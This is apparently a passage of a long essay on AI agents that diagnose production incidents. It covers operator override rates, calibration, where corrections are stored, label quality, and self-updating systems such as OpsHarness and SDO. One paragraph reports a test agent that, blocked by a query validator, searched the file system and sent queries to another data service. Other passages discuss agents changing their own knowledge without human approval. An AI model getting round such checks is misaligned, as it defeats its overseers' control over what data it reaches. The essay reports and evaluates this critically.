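
Both teams have the same override rate and comfortably satisfy the rule, but Team A misses 20 times as many errors (5 per cent of all diagnoses, compared with 0.25 per cent).

The 5 per cent threshold can also misclassify individual teams. If an agent is right 98 per cent of the time, careful operators who catch 95 per cent of its errors and reject 1 per cent of its correct answers override only 2.9 per cent of its diagnoses, so they would be classed as rubber-stamping. If an agent is right 60 per cent of the time, careless operators who catch 10 per cent of its errors and reject 5 per cent of its correct answers override 7 per cent of its diagnoses. They pass, although they accept a wrong diagnosis in 36 per cent of all incidents.

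The upper threshold has a similar problem. Operators who catch 80 per cent of that second agent's errors would override 35 per cent of its diagnoses. Under the rule, this would count as a fault in the model, yet by the earlier calculation the agent would still save them between 6 and 7 minutes per incident, before subtracting the time spent checking. A high error rate also doesn't make an agent miscalibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence is well calibrated.

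The rule works better when a team knows how accurate its agent is. Operators have to override a wrong diagnosis to catch it, so if an agent is wrong 40 per cent of the time and operators override only 3 per cent of its diagnoses, they catch at most 7.5 per cent of its errors, which can fairly be called rubber-stamping. A falling override rate is also worth investigating if the agent and the mix of incidents have stayed the same, because it might be an early sign of the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted.

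To learn more, a team has to look at the diagnoses its operators accepted. The essay recommends comparing them with the causes in postmortems, which is much better than its rule. If Teams A and B each reviewed a random sample of 200 accepted diagnoses, Team A would expect to find about 11 wrong ones and Team B one or none. But the reviewers would have to investigate the causes from scratch, because the incident record can contain the wrong diagnosis.

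### Links, confidence and alternatives

Designers of diagnostic agents mostly try to help operators check diagnoses by linking claims to evidence, stating the agent's confidence, or listing other possible causes. *JustDiag!* (2026) describes an engine that shows evidence, alternatives and uncertainty together. The paper also warns that people who trust such a system too much could still pass on its wrong diagnoses.

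Evidence links are the best protection against invented facts. If a model cites an alert that never fired, the link leads nowhere or to something else, and the operator can find out in seconds. This is valuable if current agents still invent evidence at anything like the rate in the Riddell study. Links can also expose a misread measurement if the operator opens them and knows what the measurement means. But working links did not expose the mistake about release 412, and a link to Palcuie's graph would not have helped either. Finding that all the links work may make operators more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

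An agent's stated confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated. The essay warns that AI confidence scores are poorly calibrated, so an operator can't treat 92 per cent as twice as trustworthy as 46 per cent. A team could test its own agent by grouping past diagnoses by stated confidence and checking what share of each group was right. A group labelled 90 per cent would need at least dozens of cases where the true cause is reliably known, and the result might not hold for a new kind of failure. The nurse experiment is another reason for caution, because its AI predictions were percentages and participants followed them even when the predictions were badly wrong.

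When Claude drafts a postmortem, Palcuie's team has it insert a to-do mark wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the document as official until people have resolved every mark. Palcuie says that Claude's sense of its own uncertainty is imperfect but real. A mark next to "the release changed how checkout behaves in the west" would give an operator a specific claim to check, unlike a confidence rating of "High" at the bottom of a report. The mark would help only if the agent realised that it had not checked the switch.

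Another approach is to hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* explores this for emergency medicine, using a second model that controls whether clinicians see the first one's output. The researchers simulated the clinicians' decisions, so real clinicians might react differently. The idea has some appeal for incidents, because operators can't be misled by a diagnosis they never see. But the second model would have to detect errors that the first one missed, and it might have hidden the fraud diagnosis because that diagnosis looked so unlike an ordinary server fault.

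A list of alternative diagnoses can keep an operator from fixating on one cause, but only if it includes the right one. In the Riddell study, the best model's score on the smaller system rose only from 31 to 36 per cent when its second and third choices also counted. Its score for finding the right component, regardless of fault type, rose from 36 to 52 per cent. Such a list may therefore be more useful for deciding where to look than for working out what happened.

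Giving people a choice of answers also doesn't make them much better at spotting errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on general tasks that included 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy on questions the AI had got right, but didn't meaningfully raise it on those the AI had got wrong. Incidents differ from these questions because operators can gather new evidence, but the result is still relevant because designers hope human judgement will help when the AI has low confidence.

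Rejected alternatives can also mislead operators into ruling out too much. The idle processors in the checkout report ruled out only one kind of database problem, but an operator in a hurry could have ruled out the whole database, including the full connection pool.

A better report would name the strongest rival explanation and a quick check to distinguish it from the agent's. For Palcuie's graph, the rival is a lost cache, and the check is how often the servers found what they needed in the cache. For the checkout incident, the rival is that the new code isn't running, and the check is to look at the release switch. An operator could do either check in a minute or two and would learn something the report didn't contain. She would still depend on the agent to identify the right rival. An agent with no information about release switches could not suggest looking at one, and she would have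 to remember how her team had installed release 412.

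## Where a correction is stored: instructions, runbooks, ontologies or model weights

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis corrects one investigation. A correction typed only into a conversation usually lasts no longer than the conversation, so the agent may blame a harmless release again at the next month-end. Palcuie corrected Claude's reading of the lost cache six or seven times, but a note in its instruction file fixed the error. To last, a correction has to be stored where later investigations will use it. Where it is stored affects how soon it works, how many incidents it affects and how hard it is to remove.

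### One correction in five forms

The operator in the checkout incident learned that release 412 was inactive in the west and, more generally, that a server can hold a release without running its new code. She also learned that the stock report and checkout share 200 database connections, and that the database can be causing a problem even when its processors are idle. The fact about release 412 goes out of date as soon as the team turns the switch on, while the others may hold for years. So she has to decide which of these lessons to keep, as well as where to keep them.

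| Form | What she would store | Where it applies | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in an instruction file | "Before blaming a release, check that its new code is switched on in the affected region." | Every investigation | Next session | Delete the line |
| Runbook step | "Count the busy database connections and list the programs that hold them." | Alarms that lead to this runbook | Next such alarm | Restore the old version |
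| Fact in a knowledge graph | The stock report uses the checkout connection pool | Any query that reaches the report or the pool | Next query | Delete the fact |
| Relation type in an ontology | "Uses connection pool", which can link any program to any pool | Every program and pool in the graph | Once somebody has added the facts | Remove the type, its facts and every query that relies on it |
| Training example | Evidence from the incident, paired with the correct diagnosis | Potentially every answer | After the next training run | Go back to the earlier model, or retrain without the example |

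The software loads an instruction file into the prompt at the start of every session, so the line about switches takes up space even when no release is involved. The model can also overlook or misapply it. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* examines corrections stored as runbook steps, which take up space only when an alarm leads the agent to open the runbook. But if the pool fills up again and the first symptom is slow logins, the agent will probably open the login runbook and miss the step. A graph fact would help there, provided the graph also links the login service to the pool. A training example has the widest reach, but its effects are the hardest to predict because nobody can locate it in the weights.

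None of the five forms alone would have corrected the claim about release 412, because the agent had no access to the switches. With the new instruction, it could at best have reported that it couldn't check them. It would be better to give the agent access to the missing record. Palcuie describes a tracker that his company built by hand to list major changes across its systems, because services, settings, feature switches and scheduled jobs now change constantly. Claude takes the time window of an incident, lists what changed and opens the relevant code. A tracker that covered switches and scheduled jobs would have given the checkout agent both facts it lacked.

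### Why an override needs a reason

An override by itself doesn't show why the operator rejected the proposal. The diagnosis may have been wrong, or a planned sales campaign may have made a sensible repair a bad idea that evening. If the team records both cases as "agent was wrong", it will teach the agent to avoid good answers.

*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes operator cards that have this problem. Its platform helps staff at the Chinese internet company Tencent run recommender systems, which choose the offers each user sees. When a training job fails, a language model reads the logs and sends the operator a card in the company's chat program. The card has a diagnosis, proposed settings for another attempt, the number of attempts so far, links to approve or reject, and a link for uploading different settings. Approval restarts the job with the proposed settings, and rejection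 ends the run and records a failure. If the model's confidence is below 0.4, the software disables approval and the operator has to write the settings herself.

The audit trail records who approved which change, when, and for which ticket, but the card has no field for the reason. Ao and colleagues report that some operators based their decisions on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had written down where the agent could read it. In other cases, the model's diagnosis made sense by itself but broke a business rule that the agent couldn't see. Ao and colleagues include both problems among their reasons for keeping a person at this step.

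Ao and colleagues also plan to use the share of cards on which operators upload their own settings to measure how often the agent's suggestion differs from the operator's judgement. Unless the reasons for those uploads are recorded, that share would mix wrong diagnoses with right ones that operators overruled because of a campaign, so a busy holiday season could raise it even if the agent performed no worse. There are no results yet. The pilot, in March 2026, had 16 runs from two test accounts, which they consider too few to estimate approval rates.

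Many overrides involve both a wrong diagnosis and a fact the agent had no access to. Whether the diagnosis was wrong is a separate question from whether the agent could have known better.

| | The agent could have looked up the deciding fact | The agent had no access to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | It cleared the database because the processors were idle, without counting connections | It blamed release 412 without seeing the switches |
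| Right diagnosis, unsuitable repair | It proposed sending western traffic to the east, where servers had little room | It proposed restarting the database at midnight, when a sales campaign was due to start |

Each of these mistakes calls for a different change. The agent needs a new diagnostic step for database connections, access to the switches, and a capacity check before it proposes moving traffic. For the campaign, it needs a calendar entry that expires. The campaign is not a reason to teach the agent that restarting a database is wrong.

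To keep these cases apart, an annotation has to record:

- which claim or action the operator rejected
- whether the diagnosis was wrong, incomplete, or right with an unsuitable repair
- the deciding fact and where she found it
- whether the agent had access to that fact at the time
- which services and regions the correction covers, and when it expires

For the campaign, she might write: "Diagnosis accepted. Restart refused because the spring sale opens at midnight. The agent can't see the marketing calendar. Applies until Sunday." Few operators will write that much during an outage, so she could pick one of the three outcomes when she overrides the agent and fill in the rest once customers are no longer affected, although by then she may remember her reasons less exactly.

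### What a written note can fix

The note about the lost cache fixed only that error. Palcuie says Claude will still confuse correlation with cause "in the other 99 situations". That is an experienced engineer's impression, not a count. It is plausible, though, because the note links one pattern on a graph to one cause, so it wouldn't apply to an outage with a different pattern.

A broader note might do better, depending on how the team writes it. "Do not confuse correlation with cause" must have appeared many times in Claude's training data, and it doesn't specify what to check. A more useful line would be "when two measurements rise together, name something that could have caused both, and query it". The Kiro team's rule that the agent must exclude competing explanations is an instruction of this sort, and Somarouthu valued it above any model upgrade.

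Notes that describe the system may be more useful than notes that correct a mistake. When Claude uncovered the fraud on New Year's Eve, it had Palcuie's file on how a request travels and a company-wide file that lists the main tables in the data warehouse and explains how to find others. Nobody had written either file with fraud in mind. Similarly, the note "installed releases may be inactive, and this table shows the switches" would help in more incidents than "release 412 did not cause the slowdown on the 31st".

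Tencent's platform turns such notes into agent memory automatically. Its engineers list known pitfalls in tables inside their skill files and change logs. A simple program, without a language model, copies the tables into a database that the agent consults when it plans work or diagnoses a failure, so engineers can correct the agent by correcting the documentation. When the team added instructions for a new product, the database gained 12 entries without any change to the code.

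The database held 400 entries in July 2026, and finding the right one may already be difficult. The engineers rated 392 of them "medium" in severity, so the rating hardly helps to rank them. More than half (212) are tagged "log", and only four are linked to a specific class of training failure. Ao and colleagues had built a test of the agent's diagnoses but were still collecting cases for it, so they can't yet say whether the entries improve the diagnoses.

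Old incident reviews also store corrections, because agents search them for similar cases. Palcuie warns that Claude's drafts of these reviews jump to a single root cause and lack a system's history, such as why nobody tested a backup database. He has seen unchecked drafts spread through a company and cause what he calls "a loss of truth". A later agent that reads such a draft would mistake the error for an established finding.

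### Facts and types in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "checkout runs on server 12". Its ontology defines the entity types, such as service, server or connection pool, and the relation types, which are the kinds of link allowed between them. The ontology might allow "runs on" to link a service to a server but not a server to a connection pool.

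Whether the checkout correction changes a fact or the schema depends on what the ontology already contains. If the ontology has a relation type for programs that use a connection pool, the operator only needs to add the missing link between the stock report and the pool. Checkout never calls the stock report, so if the only relation between programs is "calls", somebody has to add a new relation type before the operator can record what she found.

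A new relation type starts out empty, and filling in only some of its links can mislead an agent. If the team creates "uses connection pool" and fills it in only for checkout and the stock report, an agent that looks up what else uses the pool will find no other programs and may wrongly conclude that there are none. The team would need to load the links for every program, or mark which programs it has covered.

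An ontology can also help an agent notice missing information. If "installed on" and "active in" are separate relation types, and the agent has to establish both before it blames a release, the lack of information about the switch becomes obvious. A similar distinction came up on Tencent's platform, where staff set a weight for each offer in a table, but another system could change the weight that took effect. For one offer, the effective weight was 67 times lower than the table showed. The agent calculated the effective weight from live data, and the platform now displays both values. A graph with a single "weight" relation, filled from the table, would have contained a false value that still fit the ontology.

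#### How a graph limits an agent's queries

*Symbolic Separation* (Davletiyarov, Khan and Bartolini, 2026) uses an ontology to block invalid queries before they run. The paper's agent, built around a tool called EXASAGE, answers questions about measurements from a supercomputer with more than 980 nodes. A language model works out which measurements and times the user means. Software builds a small graph for that question, and the model writes a query over it. Ordinary code then checks the query against the ontology and rejects it if it uses an entity or relation type that the ontology lacks, or if a relation links the wrong types. For example, "contains" may only link physical things. A query for the computing jobs that a rack "contains" should fail because the ontology classes a job as a logical entity.

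The researchers had to change the schema to build this version. The earlier ontology went from the data centre down to racks and computing nodes but had no types for cooling or power equipment. The data included measurements of that equipment, but the agent couldn't reach them through the graph. An operator who had traced a failure to a chiller couldn't have recorded that in the graph either. The new ontology has 36 entity types, including chillers, pumps and circuit breakers.

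In the main test, agents had to fetch data and then produce a chart or a statistic. The best arrangement with the graph completed 12 of the 14 tasks, while the best without it completed 6, one of them with a wrong answer. But the two arrangements used different language models. The graph raised the number of completed tasks from 2 to 12 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and lowered it from 6 to 3 with GPT-OSS-120B, although 14 tasks are too few to be sure that it hindered the second model. On 75 questions that only required fetching data, the new tool got 66 right and direct access to the raw data got 36. Davletiyarov and colleagues leave questions about incidents to future work.

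During the tests, an agent that couldn't get data through the older version of the tool searched the file system, found another data service running and sent its queries there. A validator restricts an agent only if it has no other way to reach the data.

*Simplifying Root Cause Analysis in Kubernetes with StateGraph and LLM* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SynergyRCA, which uses two graphs to diagnose failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. The StateGraph contains particular programs, disks and limits, their recorded states, and when each link between them held. The MetaGraph contains only the types and the relations that can join them.

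When an error arrives, a language model predicts which type of item caused it. The software finds a path through the MetaGraph from the failing item to that type, and the model turns the path into a query. The StateGraph returns the actual items on the path with their states, and the model uses these to write its report. In one example, a job couldn't start because its section of the cluster had used its allowance of 50 "pods", the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. The path led from the job to its section, then to the allowance. The full connection pool is a similar fault, and a similar path would have led the checkout agent to it.

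The MetaGraph keeps GPT-4o from proposing connections that don't exist, such as a link from a storage volume to a network drive through a server. SynergyRCA correctly explained 549 of 619 errors in data from one working cluster and 759 of 843 in data from another. Many of its failures came from out-of-date facts, which a better schema would not fix. The software recorded states every five minutes, so the graph might show a disk as attached when the error message indicated it wasn't.

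#### Whether operators' corrections update the graph

Operators can influence both EXASAGE and SynergyRCA during an investigation. EXASAGE has the user choose when a request could refer to more than one measurement. In SynergyRCA, an operator can replace the automatic quality check and decide whether a report should be redone. Users can also edit the naming rules in SynergyRCA's prompt, such as the rule that a name ending in "-conf" probably refers to a configuration object. These edits persist, but they change only the prompt's instructions, not the graph.

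Neither study tested updating the graph or the ontology from operators' corrections. The EXASAGE researchers revised their ontology as part of their design work. In Xiang and colleagues' system, software derives the MetaGraph from the StateGraph, so a new relation type appears once the data contains an example of it. This saves work and keeps the types consistent with the data. But the software wouldn't pick up an operator's discovery about something it doesn't collect, such as a release switch, and if she added it by hand, the next rebuild would probably remove it. There is reasonably good evidence that a graph can help an agent, but the case for storing operators' corrections in one is still an inference.

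### Corrected diagnoses as training examples

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input *x* with the output *y* that the model should have produced. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the examples, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives *y* when its input is *x*. This makes the correct output more likely, as well as similar outputs for similar inputs.

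For the checkout incident, *y* might be "the stock report is holding most of the 200 database connections". Choosing *x* is harder. If it contains only the evidence in the 14:19 report, nothing in it points to the connections, so training would reward a guess. The model might then diagnose a connection pool problem whenever checkout is slow and the processors are idle. A better example would include the operator's next step, in which she asked how many connections were busy, so that the model learns to run that query. An example in which she refused a restart because of a sales campaign should either mention the campaign in *x* or be left out of the training data.

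#### The results from 2023 and 2024

Early researchers trained models on old incident records, in which engineers had written down the cause, and not on corrections of an agent's mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues used 35,820 such causes. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with BLEU-4, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. For causes, their best fine-tuned model scored 4.24, against 2.83 for the best model without fine-tuning. For mitigations, the scores were 6.76 and 2.18.

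These relative gains are large, but the measure is poor. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, scored 4.21 for causes, almost as high as the best model, although it gave only 160 different answers to 2,621 incidents. A useless answer like "There is a bug in the code" can score well because it shares words with many true causes.

Ahmed and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A team can undo this training by removing the added weights, but it would lose every correction in them because it can't remove one bad example on its own.

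In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tried placing examples in the prompt. For each new incident, their software searched an archive of 98,308 older ones and gave GPT-4 the 20 most similar, with their causes. GPT-4's answers scored 24.8 per cent higher, on average over six measures of text similarity, than those of a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on 20,000 incidents. The owners of 28 incidents also rated GPT-4's answers as more correct, at 2.47 out of 5 compared with 1.72 for the fine-tuned model.

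GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3, so this result doesn't show that examples in the prompt are better than fine-tuning. When GPT-3.5-turbo received examples in the same way, it scored below the fine-tuned GPT-3 on four of the six measures. A fair test would have fine-tuned GPT-4 as well, but the researchers considered that too expensive.

The comparison of GPT-4 with and without past incidents is more informative. Adding the 20 similar incidents raised its scores by 49.7 per cent, while adding 20 random ones raised them by only about 6 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the similar incidents, and little from seeing the format of an answer. This is encouraging for an operator who wants a correction to take effect quickly, because the agent can retrieve it from the archive at the next similar incident without any training.

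About 11 per cent of incidents had no close match in the archive. GPT-4 also scored roughly 10 per cent lower with about 160 examples than with 20, though newer models handle long prompts much better, so that figure may no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their search ignores the age of an incident, so it can return a cause that engineers have since removed. This is another reason to give corrections an expiry date.

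#### The choice in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems differ on whether to fine-tune. Xiang and colleagues decided against it for SynergyRCA, arguing that Kubernetes versions and settings change so often that repeated training would be expensive and hard to keep current. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google fine-tunes models on its internal tools, its principles for running services and its common patterns of failure, and this "significantly improves" their accuracy. They give no figures, so neither the size of the improvement nor the share that comes from operators' corrections is known.

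The two decisions can be reconciled by considering how quickly the stored knowledge changes. Google's principles and failure patterns presumably change slowly, whereas the state of a Kubernetes cluster can change within minutes. Model weights seem a reasonable place to store a habit, such as counting connections before clearing a database, but they are a bad place to store the fact that release 412 is inactive in the west, which could be false by the time the training run ends.

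### How Google turns operators' responses into labels

Google's operators accept, modify or reject the software's record of what ended an incident, and their responses become labels, or verified answers, for that incident. In the checkout incident, the operator might change "returned the western servers to release 411" to "stopped the stock report".

The label covers only the mitigation, so it would show that stopping the stock report worked, but not that the agent had wrongly diagnosed release 412 as the cause, or why. Another Google tool, IRM-Analyzer, could preserve some of this information. It uses chat messages, incident notes and commands to reconstruct what the responders did and which hypotheses they considered. Google can use the resulting human trajectory as a model for its agents. But the trajectory can include the rejected diagnosis only if the operator wrote down somewhere that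 she suspected the release and then ruled it out.

#### Bronze, silver and gold

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade their labels bronze, silver or gold. Software produces bronze labels by rules of thumb. It also produces silver labels, which must meet a minimum quality. Human experts verify gold labels. They can't verify every incident, so Google regularly picks a varied sample for them to review and uses the results to calibrate confidence in the silver labels.

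The grades matter because an agent that agrees with a wrong label looks right. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 repairs and 900 match the bronze labels, so that its precision appears to be 90 per cent. Experts review a sample of the matches and find that in 8 per cent of them, the agent and the label are both wrong. They also review the 100 mismatches and find that the agent was right in 30. The agent's true precision is then

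(900 × 0.92 + 30) / 1,000 = 85.8 per cent.

If the team had set 90 per cent as the threshold for letting the agent act alone, the agent would have wrongly passed based on the bronze labels.

Gold labels can also be wrong, since an operator's click on "accept" at 4 a.m. produces one just as an expert's study of the incident the next day does. A modified suggestion is probably more reliable than an accepted one, because the operator must have read it to change it. A team could have a second person review a sample of the accepted suggestions, particularly when the same alert soon returned.

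#### Testing an agent and training it

A team can use a label to test an agent or to train it. In a test, the software compares the agent's answer with the label without changing the agent, and people use the score to decide whether to release a new version or give the agent more autonomy. In training, the software uses the label to change the model's weights. A team shouldn't use the same incident for both, because a model trained on the answer may simply repeat it, and the score would then overstate how well the model handles new failures.

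Keeping training and test data separate takes some care. Ahmed and colleagues found that one severe failure could trigger hundreds of incident reports with identical causes, so the same answer could have ended up in both sets. They removed exact duplicates, which cut their collection of causes from 123,953 to 57,520. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also trained on older incidents and tested on newer ones.

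Google's nightly tests use a rolling set of recent incidents, which should help keep the test incidents newer than the training data. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google also uses operators' responses to refine the models, and they don't explain how it separates this use from testing. If the same responses were used for both, an agent could appear to qualify for autonomy by reproducing answers from its training.

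A failed test can lead to a correction without any model training. In one of Google's examples, AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident and didn't mitigate it. The language model that grades the agent critiqued its reasoning and filed a bug report with an improvement plan. Engineers can then address the problem in the agent's code or instructions, where they can see and reverse the change.

The team can also use labelled incidents to check a correction in any of the five forms before it goes live. It can rerun the agent on the checkout incident with the new line about release switches, and then on past incidents that a release did cause. If the agent still can't read the switches, the new line might make it hesitate over every release, including the faulty ones, and rerunning the checkout incident alone wouldn't reveal that. Both reruns need the evidence as it stood at the time, which dated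 facts like those in SynergyRCA's StateGraph would help to supply.

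## Who approves a lasting change to what the agent knows

An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis misdirects one investigation, but if the mistake reaches the agent's instructions or runbooks, it can misdirect every later investigation that uses them. Amazon and Meta have therefore tried systems in which software drafts the changes and engineers approve them. Other researchers let the agent revise its own knowledge and use automatic checks instead of a human reviewer. Those agents can use a new lesson within the hour, but the checks need a record of the right answer, which can itself be wrong.

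### Amazon's runbook study

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, Rocker D'Antonio and Harry Xie describe 17 weeks with an Amazon team that ran a data reporting service. The team received 232 tickets, and eight engineers took turns on call. For the first eight weeks, an agent consulted the runbook, earlier tickets and logs for each new ticket, then posted an assessment on it, usually within a minute.

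For the other nine weeks, a second process also ran whenever a ticket closed. It compared the agent's first assessment with what the engineers had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook and suggested edits. An engineer could turn a suggestion into a proposed change, which a colleague then reviewed.

The review stopped at least one mistake. The agent had suggested checking a log file that did not exist for that service, because it had generalised from another service's runbook. In another incident, the cause was an internal library that no runbook covered, and the agent offered a barely relevant page about dependencies. The engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing page, since the agent had nothing to draft it from.

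D'Antonio and Xie conclude that the system helped engineers resolve incidents faster and made runbooks easier to maintain, but the results in their weekly tables are less favourable.

| | Phase 1: assessments only | Phase 2: gap-finding agent added |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Alarm tickets | 68 | 135 |
| Mean time to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Customer tickets | 9 | 20 |
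| Mean time to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Runbook changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |

After the gap-finding agent was added, tickets took slightly longer to resolve and engineers changed the runbook less often. The claim of faster resolution fits only the later part of phase 1, when the weekly average for alarms fell from 12.9 days in week 3 to 0.7 in week 8. In phase 2 the average fluctuated, reaching 8.8 days in week 7. A few slow tickets can change these averages a lot, and the 11 alarms of week 3 account for half of all the days in phase 1. Without the slowest week of each phase, the average is 2.5 days in phase 1 and 3.7 in phase 2, so phase 2 still looks slower.

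This doesn't show that the gap-finding agent did harm. The engineers had twice as many tickets in phase 2, and D'Antonio and Xie observe that busy weeks left less time for documentation. The runbook had also grown by 23 per cent during phase 1, so fewer gaps may have remained. The agent's other tools also changed during the study.

The study had no control group, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If a similar team without the gap-finding agent had also slowed down in those nine weeks, the workload would probably have been the cause. The study also reports no figures from before the first agent arrived, and Phase 1 can't serve as that baseline because the agent was already assessing every ticket.

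The paper's text gives 28 runbook changes for the whole study, but its tables add up to 49. The 28 is probably the phase 1 total. Even 49 changes come to fewer than three a week, so the conclusion that eight engineers could manage the reviews still holds. But the tables count all runbook changes, not only those the agent suggested. D'Antonio and Xie report that engineers accepted most of the agent's suggestions, but they give no number and concede that their metrics are not conclusive. The study is good evidence that a team can run such a process without much work, but it offers hardly any that the process improves later investigations.

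### How Meta tests an update before its owner sees it

At Amazon, the human reviewer was the main safeguard. Meta's Diviner, which leaves every repair to operators, tests a proposed change to its knowledge before sending it to a person for approval.

The process begins with incidents that responders have already reviewed. Software condenses each one into a "failure signature" containing the context, the symptoms, the cause, the evidence that ruled out rival causes, and the mitigation. Ghosh and colleagues avoid giving the agent whole postmortems, because these mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later, and can bias the agent towards the old cause. The software indexes the context, symptoms, cause and mitigation separately, so an agent can find an old incident with similar symptoms even if its cause was different.

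After each new incident, the language model that scores Diviner's investigations goes through the saved trajectory and tags each failure with the skill or workflow involved.

When the same kind of failure recurs, software proposes a change to the smallest component that could fix it. It proposes a skill if the agent lacked a diagnostic check, a workflow change if the agent ran its checks in the wrong order, and a tool if the agent couldn't reach the evidence. For example, if an agent knew how to count database connections but did so too late, the software would propose a workflow change.

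A proposal then goes through these steps:

1. Software checks its format, owner and scope, and confirms that everything it refers to exists.
2. The old and new versions investigate the same past incidents, using only evidence saved at the time. The software withholds the confirmed cause and any later discussion.
3. The new version has to do better on the failures that prompted it, without doing materially worse on other relevant incidents in accuracy, grounding, speed or use of tools.
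4. The engineer who owns the skill or workflow reads the change, the reasons for it and the test results, then approves, revises or rejects it.
5. An approved change gets a new version number, so that Meta can monitor it and undo it.

When the paper was written, Meta had completed more than 100 of these cycles, which produced about 30 proposals for new skills. Owners accepted 90 per cent of the proposals that reached them. That figure excludes everything the earlier tests rejected. Like a low override rate, it could reflect either good proposals or inattentive owners.

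Measured quality rose by 20 to 40 per cent in skills that were updated and evaluated again. Across all of Diviner's evaluations, the score for useful direction rose by about 5 per cent. Some of the improvement in the updated skills might have happened anyway, because Meta picks skills for repair after they have done badly, and a skill that has just had an unlucky run will usually do better next time.

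Ghosh and colleagues caution that there have been few incidents since the changes, that the mix of incidents may have shifted, and that the figures do not establish that updates improve later investigations. To establish that, Meta would have to run the old and new versions on later incidents that were not used to write or test the update.

### Systems that approve their own lessons

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, replace the owner's approval with further tests. Their system, OpsHarness, is a store of knowledge and tools added to a general agent such as Claude Code. After an incident, an engineer gives the diagnosis a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and enters the actual cause. OpsHarness looks for steps that correct investigations share, and for the point where an incorrect one went wrong. It then proposes to add, change or delete individual rules, diagnostic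 steps, workflows or tools.

Each proposal has to pass two gates. Let Δ*A* be the change in the share of incidents that the agent diagnoses correctly, and Δ*C* the percentage change in its average cost, counted in tokens. On the incidents that prompted the proposal, the first gate essentially requires

Δ*A* ≥ 0, Δ*C* ≤ 5%, and either Δ*A* > 0 or Δ*C* < 0.

A proposal that leaves accuracy the same but makes the agent slightly cheaper to run can pass the first gate. The second gate applies only the first two conditions, to a separate and varied set of past incidents. A proposal that fails can be revised and resubmitted up to three times. The gates rejected 37 per cent of proposals on average, and the rest took effect without anyone's approval.

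The gates were essential when Huang and colleagues had four models diagnose a long series of incidents, with a revision after each of 12 batches. In the last batch, the full system's first answer was right 83 per cent of the time on average, against 43 per cent for a version that never revised itself. A version that kept any lesson that helped with its own source incidents was right only 33 per cent of the time, so learning without proper checks was worse than not learning at all. In one case, after several network failures, this version began to give network anomalies more weight. It then blamed the network for processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

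An example from a cloud company the paper calls Company A shows how quickly the full system can learn. After an alert reported that lookups were failing, OpsHarness suggested three causes. The engineer on call found that the third, a database synchronisation fault, was right and confirmed it with one line of feedback. Within the hour, OpsHarness had written and tested a new lesson, and an engineer had agreed that it matched the failure, although the two gates don't require an engineer's agreement. When the failure returned the next day, OpsHarness put the right cause first and finished in under two minutes.

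Across six combinations of agent and model, agents with OpsHarness averaged 0.74 on Company A's incidents for top-1 accuracy, the share of incidents in which the first answer is right. The same agents without OpsHarness averaged 0.24. They also lacked its initial instructions and its profile of the company's data, so the difference isn't due to self-revision alone. The researchers tested on only about 18 incidents, the last fifth of the 88 confirmed incidents in Company A's data.

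Public benchmarks give a better idea of what the learning contributed. The plain agents were right 36.1 per cent of the time, OpsHarness without learning 41.4 per cent, and OpsHarness with learning 59.0 per cent, so most of the gain on those tests came from the lessons.

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes SDO, a University of Washington agent that relies on much weaker checks. After resolving an incident, SDO writes a playbook for recognising and repairing the fault. It also writes a detector, a small program that watches for the same condition and brings up the playbook. Before SDO can save them, software checks that the detector compiles and that the playbooks it names exist. Engineers can read, edit or undo every change, but SDO saves changes without waiting for their approval.

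These checks cover a lesson's form but don't establish that it is true. SDO treats an incident as over when all its detectors report a healthy system. In the checkout incident, the rollback to release 411 would have met that test until 15:00, so SDO could have stored it as the repair. SDO confirms a playbook's conditions before using it, but if the condition were "checkout slowed soon after a release", any release on the afternoon of the next month-end would satisfy it.

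The argument for accepting that risk is that the agent can use a new lesson sooner. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, a support agent on the cloud platform Volcano Engine. In June 2025 a failed host machine cut off one customer, and Vigil learned a temporary workaround from an analyst's reply and a support document. When another customer reported the same failure later that day, Vigil supplied the workaround before an analyst stepped in. If someone busy with the outage had needed to approve the lesson first, it would probably have arrived too late.

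### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar faults

Vigil's second customer had the same problem as the first, and OpsHarness's lookup failure was also a repeat. An agent that remembers past incidents should do well on repeats, so it would be more informative to know how memory affects its handling of new ones.

SDO's best-known result also came from repeats. *The Long Game*, the Washington team's article for SIGOPS, a society of computer systems researchers, reports that stored reviews cut the mean time to repair by 38 per cent. But the reviews came from an earlier run of the same benchmark, so the agent had, in effect, already seen the test.

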